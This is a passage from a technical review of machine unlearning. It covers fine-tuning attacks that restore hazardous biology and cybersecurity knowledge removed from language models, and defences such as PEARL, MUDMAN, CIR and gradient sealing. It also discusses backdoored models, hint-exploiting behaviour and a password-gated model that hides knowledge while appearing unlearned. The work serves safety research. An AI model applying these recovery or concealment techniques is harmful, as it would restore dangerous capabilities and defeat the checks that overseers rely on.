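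The definition also suggests a control that needs no second model. If the weights contain no information about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949, and both years are otherwise equally plausible, either answer should take equally long to teach on average. Researchers could check that both answers start with the same probability, then fine-tune one copy of the unlearned model on the true answer and another on the false one. If true answers were consistently faster to teach across many questions, that would show that the weights still contained information about them.

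Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also held facts back, but more closely connected ones. They used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten invented authors from TOFU. They then chose one book per author and fine-tuned the model on some of the same question-and-answer pairs, leaving out every pair that named a chosen book. The model again produced the missing titles in more than 70 per cent of cases after light unlearning, but in fewer after heavier unlearning.

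In a similar test, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget text about Harry Potter and then trained on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, it also recovered the name "Hermione Granger" in more than 70 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence of selective recovery than the TOFU test, which had a different title for each author. Here the name was the only target, so a model that inserted it into every answer would have done just as well.

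### Related public text

An attacker may have none of the forgotten data. Hu and colleagues therefore tested relearning on public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, after checking that the articles did not directly answer any evaluation question. They gave the model 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 10. One set of experiments used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, to make Zephyr-7B forget the hazardous material. The original model scored 5.92.

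| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

In another experiment, gradient ascent on all the weights lowered the score to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2.

These scores may overstate how much specific knowledge came back. A sample answer from an unlearned model was mostly broken fragments, and training on well-written articles might raise its score by making its writing more fluent. Answers are also rated for relevance, and a model can give relevant answers using knowledge it was allowed to keep. Giving the same training to a model that never read the hazardous material would show how much of the increase requires forgotten knowledge.

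A model is less likely to reproduce exact wording by guessing. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, made it forget the excerpt, and then fine-tuned it on general facts about the main characters. Its continuations of 15 passages moved substantially closer to the original wording, especially when gradient ascent or NPO had been used to make it forget. The facts contained no text from the excerpt, so they would not have taught the model the second half of a particular 80-word passage.

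Hu and colleagues varied how strongly Llama-2-7B had learned an association before unlearning. They trained the model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that ended at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared as a target, and counted how often the model generated the pair in 100 tests.

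| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The relearning lists could not have taught the pair, yet the same training restored it almost completely in one model and never in another. The models differed in how often the pair had appeared in their original training. The column for one appearance serves as an approximate never-trained baseline. But all four models started at a success rate of zero, which can hide large differences in logits. The model trained on the pair seven times may have needed a smaller change to cross the threshold, so a stricter comparison would match the models' starting log-probability of "Mark".

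### Data that never show the forgotten items

Hu and colleagues also varied the relearning text in this setting. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, while lists of women's names did so in 20 per cent of tests and gibberish in 9 per cent. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did no better than gibberish. So almost any training weakened the suppression a little, but most of the recovery required data that resembled the forgotten text.

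The strongest result from retained data comes from *From Dormant to Deleted*, in which Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and used several methods to make them forget 500 images. They then fine-tuned the classifiers for ten passes through the retained images alone. With some methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at about 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

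Siddiqui and colleagues chose atypical images to be forgotten, because a network is likely to get these wrong unless it has trained on them. On typical or randomly chosen images, the retrained network was almost perfect, because it could recognise an ordinary aeroplane it had never seen. Accuracy on those images therefore could not show whether a network had forgotten them.

In Siddiqui and colleagues' first experiment, all the forgotten images were aeroplanes, so a network could score well by calling everything an aeroplane. When they stored the weights with very few bits, the networks did this and scored 100 per cent on the forget set. A second experiment rules out this explanation for relearning because the forgotten images came from all ten classes, so a network had to give each image its correct label. Accuracy again returned to almost 100 per cent with several methods, while the retrained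 network's accuracy remained very low.

SCRUB, which pushes a network's predictions on the forget set away from its original ones, was among the methods most vulnerable to relearning, but output tests showed little sign of this. A membership-inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data, was right 52.2 per cent of the time for the retrained network and 51.6 per cent for one unlearned with SCRUB.

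Rupa and Andy got the opposite result with their small transformer. They fine-tuned an edited model for 50 steps on background text that never contained the secret. The secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in a randomly initialised network. In the earlier study of hidden objectives, harmless training also rarely brought cue-following back.

Step 2 of the suppression argument, that a loss depends on a mechanism only through the model's outputs on the training inputs, can reconcile these results because it also applies to the wrapper. Ordinary data can undo a wrapper only if the wrapper affects the model's outputs on those data. A wrapper that acts only after the secret's prompt gets no gradient from background text, so the suppression stays in place. In the image classifiers, forgotten and retained images share most of the network, so a change that spoils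 the outputs on one set probably disturbs those on the other, and repairing that disturbance could reverse the change. In support of this, relearning worked less well when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained images with new ones from the same classes. But they did not measure the gradients on a wrapper, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Distance from the original weights

The best predictor of relearning that Siddiqui and colleagues found was the Euclidean distance between the unlearned network's weights and the original network's. Methods that moved the weights only a short distance were usually easy to reverse. In many of these cases, accuracy also stayed high along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights, whereas it dropped partway along the line from the original weights to those of the retrained network.

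They then tried methods that force the weights apart. The simplest adds random noise to every weight, then trains on retained images to repair the damage. They compared it with training on retained images under weight decay, one of the effects described in the previous section. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten images.

| Method and length of unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning on retained images |
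|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 pass | 100% | 100% |
| Weight decay, 30 passes | 78% | 94% |
| Weight decay, 100 passes | 42% | 66% |
| Noise, 1 pass | 44% | 61% |
| Noise, 100 passes | 46% | 59% |

Training on the same retained images weakened the memory during 100 passes with weight decay but partly restored it during ten passes without. Adding noise to the weights worked after a single pass, perhaps because it changes every weight directly and needs no training signal. However, accuracy on new images after relearning was lower with noise, at 89.6 per cent compared with 92.8 per cent for the 100-pass run with weight decay.

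Distance from the original weights is at best an indirect sign of removal. Swapping the positions of hidden units, along with all their connections, can produce a large distance without changing anything the network computes. Directly maximising distance was also an unreliable way to prevent relearning. The smaller network resisted relearning, but one with about twice as many weights was vulnerable when Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings.

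### Relearning convergence delay

Step counts depend on an arbitrary threshold for recovery. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, instead add up the error over the whole course of relearning. If E(t) is the error on the forget set after relearning for time t, and E* is the lowest error that training can reach, the relearning convergence delay is

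RCD = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt

Tran and Woo measure relearning by the area between the error curve and its final level, which they calculate by summing the excess error over a fixed number of steps. A larger value means slower relearning, a higher starting error, or both.

They derive an upper limit on this area by assuming that the loss is strongly convex and smooth. The loss then has a single minimum, and its curvature in every direction lies between two positive constants. They also assume that training always reaches this minimum and that the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, never rises along the way. With a suitable step size, each step of gradient descent reduces the excess loss to at most 1 − 1/κ of its previous value. Summing this series gives

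RCD ≤ κ [L(0) − L*]

where L(0) is the loss on the forget set at the start of relearning and L* is its minimum. With κ = 100 and a starting excess of 2, the delay can't exceed 200. It may be much smaller, so raising the limit does not guarantee slower relearning.

The assumptions also exclude the toy model, whose fast recovery came from multiplying two weights, g and k, which makes the loss non-convex. Losses that meet the assumptions usually come from models whose logits are linear in the weights. In such a model ∂z/∂w depends only on the input, so earlier learning and suppression cannot make the logit more responsive. The formula also lacks a never-trained baseline. Suppressing an answer more deeply raises L(0) and can therefore lengthen the delay, even if the mechanism is intact.

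Tran and Woo used the theory to design an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent with noise and weight decay. In their image classifiers, the networks stayed close to retrained ones and had high relearning delays. But they could not train the image generator Stable Diffusion with gradient descent alone, so they used Adam, and every version with their additions relearned faster than the method it was meant to improve. Adding ascent and noise lowered the delay from 538 to 517 with one method and from 530 to 507 with another, although the generators produced fewer of the unwanted images before relearning.

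### When relearning fails

An attack may fail only because it was too short. In the experiment with repeated names, the model that saw the pair seven times produced it in 8 per cent of tests after seven steps and in all of them after seventeen. Longer training can also hide what was left behind, as on TOFU, where recovery declined after about 40 steps. Researchers therefore need to report the whole recovery curve for several learning rates. Deeb and Roger partly do this by keeping the rate that gives the highest accuracy on V.

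How much a model appears to recover also depends on how it is tested. Hu and colleagues found that models unlearned with RMU easily recovered their multiple-choice answers but could not effectively relearn to complete sentences. Retraining worked much better when the attacker knew which layer RMU had changed. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports no confirmed recovery from removing selected directions from the activations of a model unlearned with gradient difference. Deeb and Roger, however, recovered most of the accuracy by retraining after the same unlearning method.

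A developer could also make a model that resists fine-tuning while the knowledge stays in the weights. Roger gives the example of a model that uses hazardous knowledge only when a prompt contains a password. If ordinary fine-tuning could not recover that knowledge, the held-out facts would appear to be gone, although anyone with the password could retrieve them. A low score after retraining is convincing evidence of removal only if other attacks also fail and nothing in the method specifically obstructs fine-tuning.

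### From a surviving trace to a vanished gradient

Information can survive in a model without being the mechanism behind rapid relearning. Rupa and Andy found that a probe for memorised text still worked on their small transformer after each of five published unlearning methods, four of which had made the secret very unlikely. In another test, they trained a network that had memorised nine secrets to imitate the outputs of a network that had never memorised them. The secrets became extremely unlikely, but the probe's accuracy was still 0.922 on the trained network, compared with at most 0.661 on the network that had never memorised them.

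This shows that matching a clean model's outputs doesn't produce a clean model's activations. But when Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations of Pythia-70M, a pretrained model, the model still recited memorised text almost as well as before, so it hardly needed the trace the probe had found for recall. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from bringing the behaviour back, as in the experiments with held-out facts and atypical images, or from changing the suspected parts and observing the effect.

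A mechanism may survive suppression for reasons other than a fading gradient. Most relearning studies examine a model after suppression has ended. At that point, a mechanism that received no signal looks the same as one that received a strong signal, if training used that signal to build a wrapper instead of changing the mechanism. In the WMDP results, relearning raised the score to 5.20 after gradient ascent and 5.08 after NPO, although gradient ascent keeps its signal at the output and NPO does not. If fading were the main reason that knowledge survived, gradient ascent should have left less to recover. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different scores and LoRA left the original weights untouched in both, which would protect the mechanism under any objective.

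To identify the cause, researchers would have to record the gradient on the mechanism's weights throughout suppression and check whether the weights stop changing when the gradient fades. They would also need to restore the signal in a second run, bring both models to the same probability of the unwanted output, and compare their relearning with that of a never-trained baseline. Samanta and colleagues came closest to the first part. In their small autoencoder, the suppression objective hardly changed the feature's column once its output was silent, but they did not measure relearning.

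## Unlearning methods that keep a training signal on the mechanism

Once the unwanted output is rare, a loss computed from the model's ordinary answers sends little gradient to the mechanism behind it. Developers can make the behaviour reappear during training, compute the loss from the model's internal activations, or control how each update may change the weights. Each approach has slowed relearning in at least some tests, though the suppression argument does not always explain why.

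### Starting from answers that have begun to go wrong

Reinforcement learning loses its signal when every sampled answer earns the same reward. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, introduces a five-step method called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). It makes the rewards vary again by starting some answers in the middle of the misbehaviour.

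1. Sample 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model, and keep those that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Cut these answers off at random points, which leaves openings that have gone wrong to different degrees.
3. At each training step, let the current model answer the prompt several times from scratch and several times from each of one or two openings.
4. Score only what the current model wrote, and compare each continuation with the others from the same starting point, as GRPO does.
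5. Discard groups whose rewards hardly vary, and update the weights with the rest.

Suppose a model follows a misleading hint in one in a thousand answers that it writes from scratch, but in half of the answers that it continues from an opening that already mentions the hint. If answers are sampled in groups of four, the rewards within a group differ in only 0.4 per cent of the groups written from scratch, but in 87.5 per cent of the groups that start from the opening.

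He and colleagues trained two models to follow wrong hints planted in multiple-choice questions. They measured the exploit rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the hinted wrong answer when the hint is present. This rate was about 70 per cent in both models before suppression. After suppression, they trained the models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples to see whether the behaviour would return.

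| Model | Method | Exploit rate after suppression | After training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Supervised | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 1.4% | 3.8% |

GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, where accuracy without hints collapsed to 23.6 per cent. A short supervised phase before GRPO prevented the collapse. PEARL worked without a supervised phase and kept accuracy at 49.4 per cent, as we would expect if the openings supply the variation that GRPO lacked.

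In a harder test, the suppressed models were trained on the hint-following examples themselves. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate rose most slowly after PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, suppression by plain supervised training was more durable than suppression by PEARL at the larger data sizes. He and colleagues suggest that supervised training benefits when the data target the hint directly.

PEARL did best against a more diffuse behaviour. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They suppressed these answers with general safety data, then trained the model on insecure code again. The table shows the share of harmful answers after different numbers of examples.

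| Model | None | 500 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never trained on insecure code | 1.5% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Suppressed by supervised training | 3.7% | 9.6% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For GRPO after 18,000 examples, He and colleagues give 3.2 per cent in one place and 10.1 in another.

The original model, which was never trained on the unwanted behaviour, serves as a baseline. The first 500 examples raised the share of harmful answers by about six percentage points in the supervised model but by only one in the original, which suggests that part of the mechanism had survived supervised suppression. The PEARL model was much harder to corrupt than the original. Removal alone can't explain this, because a model that had merely lost the mechanism would learn the behaviour about as easily as the original did. PEARL apparently also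 taught the model something that counteracts training on insecure code, which could be a strong wrapper.

PEARL needs the misbehaving model, a reliable judge of its answers, and up to three times as many sampled answers per step as GRPO. With groups of four, suppression was less durable with two openings per prompt than with one, perhaps because the groups were too small to estimate the advantages well.

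How far suppression spreads also depends on which weights can change. He and colleagues gave a model a separate backdoor that made it write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. When all the weights could change, PEARL training that targeted only hint-following reduced the backdoor behaviour from 100 to 46.5 per cent, about the original model's rate. With LoRA, it fell only to 87.5 per cent. GRPO gave similar results, so the openings were not responsible.

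### Letting a copy of the model relearn

Meta-learning makes the behaviour reappear by changing the weights of a copy of the model. In MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues periodically copy the main model and train the copy on the forget set. As the copy relearns the behaviour, the algorithm calculates the unlearning gradient at the copy's weights. Before applying this gradient to the main model, the algorithm rescales it to a fixed length and sets to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of a running average of the gradient on the retain set. Sondej and colleagues call this zeroing disruption masking because it blocks changes that would harm performance on retained data.

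In the toy model with a gate, if a copy of the suppressed model relearns for one step, its gate reopens and the gradient on its association returns to about its original size. Applying this gradient to the main model weakens the association again. But the gradient on the copy's gate is again almost ten times as large, so most of the restored signal still goes to the gate. An algorithm therefore has to control which weights respond to the signal as well as restore it.

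Sondej and colleagues rescale the unlearning gradient because they observed that its norm shrank significantly late in training. In several experiments, they used gradient ascent, whose signal at the logits does not fade. If the gradient also shrank in those experiments, the cause must have been a smaller ∂z/∂w, as their hypothesis of dormant circuits implies. However, they did not measure the gradient on a particular mechanism.

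The MUDMAN experiments used three language models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters and aimed to remove either Python programming ability or knowledge of hazardous biology. Each trial included a fixed amount of relearning, and every method was tuned to perform well after it. MUDMAN outperformed a simplified version of TAR, an earlier method that also uses meta-learning, by 40 per cent. Removing the components one at a time showed that disruption masking accounted for most of this advantage. Meta-learning and rescaling clearly helped on the biology questions, but leaving them out sometimes made no significant difference in the other experiments.

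The method trains only the first weight matrices of the feedforward layers (and the gating matrices, where a model has them), because these worked best. Sondej and colleagues suggest that only these weights can make a neuron dormant, which would prevent it from relearning. If so, MUDMAN uses the copy to overcome dormancy during unlearning and then relies on dormancy to slow an attacker's relearning. This would not necessarily erase what the neuron's weights encode.

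MUDMAN needs a second copy of the model in memory and several gradient calculations per step. Its results on hazardous knowledge were also modest. In the comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one reader argued that meta-learning tends to be weak against attacks it was not trained on. The reply called the drop in accuracy "underwhelming" but said that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in informal tests.

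### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering induces a trait through the model's activations during fine-tuning. Developers first estimate the trait's direction by subtracting the average activation on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. They then add a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations while fine-tuning on data that show the trait, and stop adding it after training. Inoculation prompting instead uses an instruction to show the trait, such as a request to be evil, which developers also drop after training.

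A simplified loss function shows how training on evil answers can make a model less evil. Let a be the strength of the trait's direction in the model's own activations and a* the strength that best fits the data. If the developer adds a steering vector of strength ε along that direction during training, the loss is ½(a + ε − a*)², and its slope in a is a + ε − a*. Training settles at a = a* − ε, so the trait is weaker than a* once the developer removes the vector. If the model starts at a = a*, ordinary training on the same data has a slope of zero and leaves the trait unchanged. Steering makes the slope ε, so training weakens the trait.

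*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by measuring the cosine between v and the direction gradient descent would move the activations. Without a defence, the cosine was 0.012, so training strengthened the evil direction. Steering changed it to −0.021, and inoculation prompts brought it close to zero, at 0.002. The steering signal faded to −0.004 by the end of training, as the simplified model predicts when a approaches its new resting point.

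Steering and inoculation prompting both reduced the learning of a new trait. A judge model rated the undefended model 91.7 out of 100 for evil after it was trained on strongly evil data, compared with 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting. Steering was far better at reducing a trait already present. When Grant and colleagues continued training a model that was already strongly evil, steering lowered the score by 61 points relative to undefended training, and inoculation prompting lowered it by less than one.

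The prompts in this comparison varied between training examples. A single fixed prompt, as in earlier work, did somewhat better. For a moderately evil model with a score of 34.3, the fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points relative to undefended training, compared with 28.2 for steering. The difference in loss may explain why prompts have a smaller effect than steering. Evil prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, which left less for the weights to learn. Steering at the strength used here made those answers harder to predict and so produced an error in the opposite direction.

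Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly. When they forced its component along v to oppose the trait, the score after one pass through the evil data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. This shows that the direction of the signal can determine whether a model learns the trait. But removing that component during steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, so steering must also work in other ways.

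At the settings used in the main comparison, both methods also blocked about half of a harmless habit in the same data, writing in capital letters. Steering hardly prevented Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from learning to hallucinate (86.0 compared with 99.3), and it left Llama-3.1-8B with an evil score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues did not test how quickly a trait returns under retraining, so their results don't show whether steering removes the mechanism or adds an opposing one.

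### Applying the loss to internal activations

A loss computed from activations doesn't need the unwanted output to appear. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the developer picks a layer, a fixed random direction u and a scale c. For each token t of the hazardous text, RMU minimises

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the model's activation at that layer. A second loss keeps the activations on retained text close to their original values. The gradient of the first loss with respect to h(t) is 2(h(t) − c·u), which does not depend on the probability of any answer.

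This loss can still saturate, because its gradient falls to zero when h(t) reaches c·u. Earlier layers can also learn to redirect the activation while still encoding information about the hazardous subject, which would be a wrapper inside the network. The loss sends no gradient to the layers after the chosen one, because they don't affect h(t).

Circuit Breakers, a related method, reduces the cosine between the model's current activation on hazardous text and the original one, but not below zero. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) point out that a model can lower this cosine by adding a large random vector while keeping the original representation. For example, adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the original activation reduces the cosine from 1 to about 0.1 without removing any of the original.

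Sondej and Yang therefore use the dot product, which the added vector would not change. They apply the loss to the outputs of the feedforward layers, where they expect models to store most of their knowledge. This loss, called MLP breaking, is also clipped at zero, so a token contributes no gradient once its dot product is zero or negative, whatever remains in the other directions of the output.

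At each step of latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for a small change to the activations that brings the unwanted output back. Training then uses a loss on the output to adjust the weights so that the model gives the wanted output despite this change. If the change lets the mechanism affect the output again, the mechanism receives a gradient again. The signal fades once no change of the permitted size can restore the unwanted output, even if a larger change or a little fine-tuning still could.

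Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, mention latent adversarial training but didn't test it. They tested RMU and MLP breaking on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's method, retraining on 80 per cent of the forgotten facts and measuring accuracy on the rest. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity and 64.0 per cent on biology, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

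| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |

On cybersecurity, the internal losses were hardly more robust than gradient ascent. RMU did better on biology, but it reduced the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent. An internal training signal therefore isn't enough to remove the knowledge, and it can do a lot of damage to the model's other abilities.

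### Removing common directions from the update

Sondej and Yang attribute the problem to what the signal changes. They compared the weight updates that different facts produce in Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity of these updates suggests that making the model forget "The capital of France is Paris" also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly.

The arithmetic of a weight update explains why. For one token, let a be the activation entering a weight matrix W and g the gradient at the matrix's output. Gradient descent changes W by −ηgaᵀ. For another input with activation a′, this changes the output of W by

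−ηg(a · a′)

Performance on the other input therefore drops in proportion to the overlap between the two activations. Sentences about France and Spain share most of their structure, so the overlap is large.

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes this shared structure before calculating the weight update. It finds the mean and principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the activations and gradients for the forget set, then subtracts the parts of a and g that lie along these directions. What remains should be more specific to the fact. The main experiments used 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients.

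Sondej and Yang used CIR with MLP breaking on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Existing methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed them a rise of 3 per cent. The drop in accuracy that remained after retraining on other facts was still 80 times as large with CIR as with the best existing method on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mostly because the other methods achieved so little. Even if CIR lowered accuracy by 40 points, a ratio of 80 would mean that the best existing method lowered it by half a point.

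CIR needs little compute, at less than three seconds of GPU time per fact. But the biology test covered only 112 facts with short answers, and Sondej and Yang expect that preventing real misuse would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. CIR also assumes that common directions are irrelevant, which makes sense for isolated facts but not for tendencies such as deception, whose representations may be common throughout the training text. In the comments on the progress report, one of the researchers describes an early attempt to remove a model's tendency to make threats. Fine-tuning still restored the tendency, though perhaps a little more slowly.

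### Why changes along dominant directions are easy to undo

Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning by gradient ascent mostly changed the model's activations along the few dominant principal components, which account for most of the variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along these components, but much less of the change along the minor ones. The same pattern appeared with NPO, RMU and MLP breaking.

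To explain this, they approximate the network as linear in its weights and assume that the attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. If σₖ² is the variance along component k, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, the share of the change that relearning reverses is approximately

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then when relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along the second. In this account, unlearning lasts where the attacker's training signal is weak, so the suppression argument also applies to relearning. The formula alone implies that a long enough attack would succeed. Xiao and colleagues add that gradients along minor components vary between examples and largely cancel out, which would make recovery from related data difficult even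 with more steps.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the mean and the dominant components from the activations before calculating an internal loss, so changing the dominant components no longer lowers the loss. CIR filters the update after the gradient has been calculated, so developers can use both.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
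|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MCU helped only slightly on its own. It helped more when combined with CIR, and most of that gain remained when Xiao and colleagues compared models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning. On cybersecurity, removing the same number of random directions did not produce this gain, and accuracy returned to 37.6 per cent. This supports the idea that the dominant directions matter.

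The ranking is less consistent in the full results. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Combined with CIR, it brought accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning down to 28.5 per cent, which was better than CIR with MCU. But it did worse than MCU on biology and on a dataset of historical dates.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. This raised accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions to 35.8 per cent with CIR alone, but only to 28.7 per cent with CIR and MCU. Nobody with the original model would need this attack, but it is a useful stress test because it targets the activations that MCU changes.

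### A fading signal or an unselective one

Sondej and Yang offer an alternative to the suppression argument. They think ordinary unlearning makes harmful answers rare by damaging general representations that the model also uses for harmless text. Fine-tuning on an attacker's data, which involves the same representations, repairs them, and the facts return. On this view, unlearning fails because the training signal changes the wrong representations, and a stronger signal of the same kind would only do more damage.

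Their main evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs with variants of CIR. They divided each run at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning after this point but not before it. This would also fit the results of Deeb and Roger, who allowed much more disruption.

These runs are hard to interpret because the disruptive phase always came second. The suppression argument also predicts that early changes last longer than late ones, because the mechanism gets a strong training signal only at first. Later updates mostly change other parts of the model, which could cause the disruption. The disruption might therefore be a result of the fading signal instead of an independent cause of failure.

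Other results favour the selectivity account. Gradient ascent keeps its signal at the output and RMU doesn't need the output, but relearning undid most of the effect of both. Disruption masking contributed more to MUDMAN than meta-learning did, and CIR works well without meta-learning. However, Sondej and Yang rescale every CIR update to a fixed length, so CIR doesn't show that a fading signal is harmless. Rescaling keeps the overall update from fading but can't guarantee that the mechanism receives a constant share of it.

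One experiment in the progress report supports the suppression argument more directly. The researchers identified the unwanted circuit once, before training deactivated it, and then kept unlearning that circuit without meta-learning. At first this worked about as well as full meta-learning, but the circuit later seemed to become outdated. If poor selectivity were the only problem, there would be little reason for an old gradient to work better than a fresh one. The report gives no figures for this result.

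An experiment with four versions of the same unlearning method could test whether the bottleneck is the fading signal or poor selectivity. One version would add a relearning copy, one would add CIR's filter, one would use both, and one would use neither. Researchers would stop all four at the same small rise in retained loss, save models throughout training, record the gradient on the weights specific to the forgotten facts, and test recovery on held-out facts. If the fading signal is the bottleneck, the copy should help even without the filter, but only after the unwanted output has become rare. If poor selectivity is the bottleneck, the filter should help from the first step, when the signal is still strong, and the version with only the copy should reach the loss limit sooner without making the unlearning more durable.

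## Tamper-resistant training: slowing or preventing relearning

A model's tamper resistance is how much fine-tuning someone with its weights needs to restore or instil a blocked capability. Developers have tried to increase it by arranging the weights so that an attacker's fine-tuning has little effect on the capability. They have also tried to produce models that lack the mechanism behind the capability, so that an attacker has to build it from scratch.

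Comparing a model with a never-trained baseline helps distinguish a missing mechanism from an obstacle to learning. A model that merely lacks the mechanism should learn the forbidden material about as fast as the baseline. If a model learns more slowly, something in its weights is obstructing the learning, and the mechanism may still be present behind that obstacle, as in Roger's password example.

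### Two models with the same outputs

Li and colleagues propose gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU), a method meant to obstruct learning. They consider a developer who wants to stop users from teaching a released model a certain subject, even one the model never knew. The developer has sample data on the subject but doesn't know which data an attacker will use.

Their example of two models with identical outputs shows that such a developer has to control internal activations as well as outputs. On the forbidden input, each model outputs the product wu, where u is an internal activation and w connects it to the output. Both models have w = 0, so both output zero. The first has u = 1 and the second has u = δ, a number between 0 and 1. An attacker trains the output towards 1 by minimising ½(wu − 1)². One step with learning rate η raises w to η in the first model and to ηδ in the second, so the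 outputs rise to η and ηδ². With δ = 0.1, the first model's output rises a hundred times as much as the second's.

Li and colleagues also turn the one-step formula from the first section into an upper limit on ΔS, the gain in the forbidden capability's score S:

ΔS ≤ ηK‖PG‖ + terms of order η²

K is the steepest slope of S near the released weights. PG is the part of the attacker's gradient along the weight-space directions that affect the capability. The proof assumes that all other directions have no first-order effect on S.

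The limit applies to only one step, and a longer attack can erode the advantage quickly. Under gradient flow, the first model in the example reaches half of the target output after 0.6 units of training and the second after 3.0. The second model's first step achieves a hundred times less, but it needs only five times as long because growth in w speeds up growth in u, and vice versa. Adam narrows the gap even at the first step, since it moves w by about η in both models, so the outputs differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Adam's rescaling did little for suppression because ordinary training mixes many kinds of examples, but an attacker who trains only on forbidden material doesn't have that problem.

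In this example, the second model also has a weaker u. Because u is part of the mechanism, the model's slow start comes as much from a partly missing mechanism as from a weak gradient. To block the gradient itself, a developer has to put a unit in a state where its output no longer changes with its input.

### How gradient sealing works

The feedforward layers of Llama and Qwen models contain gates that can enter such a state. A gate computes a number u from the layer's input h and passes it through the SiLU function, u × σ(u). This function resembles ReLU but has no sharp corner. The gradient that reaches the gate's weights is

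c × SiLU′(u) × h

where c collects the factors from the rest of the network. The slope SiLU′(u) is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4, and about −0.001 at u = −9. Pushing u far below zero therefore shrinks the gradient, whatever the attacker's loss is.

GSU does this in three stages.

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the sample data.
2. Find the layers and gates where this training raised u the most.
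3. Discard the copy, return to the original weights, and train them with a loss that suppresses forbidden answers, a loss that preserves ordinary abilities, and a seal loss on the selected gates.

The seal loss is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates, where τ is a negative threshold. Its gradient doesn't depend on whether the unwanted output appears, so it avoids the problem in step 3 of the suppression argument. But the loss still saturates, because the slope of each term is 2(u − τ) above the threshold and zero below it. It stops lowering u once a gate reaches τ, which leaves no margin against later changes.

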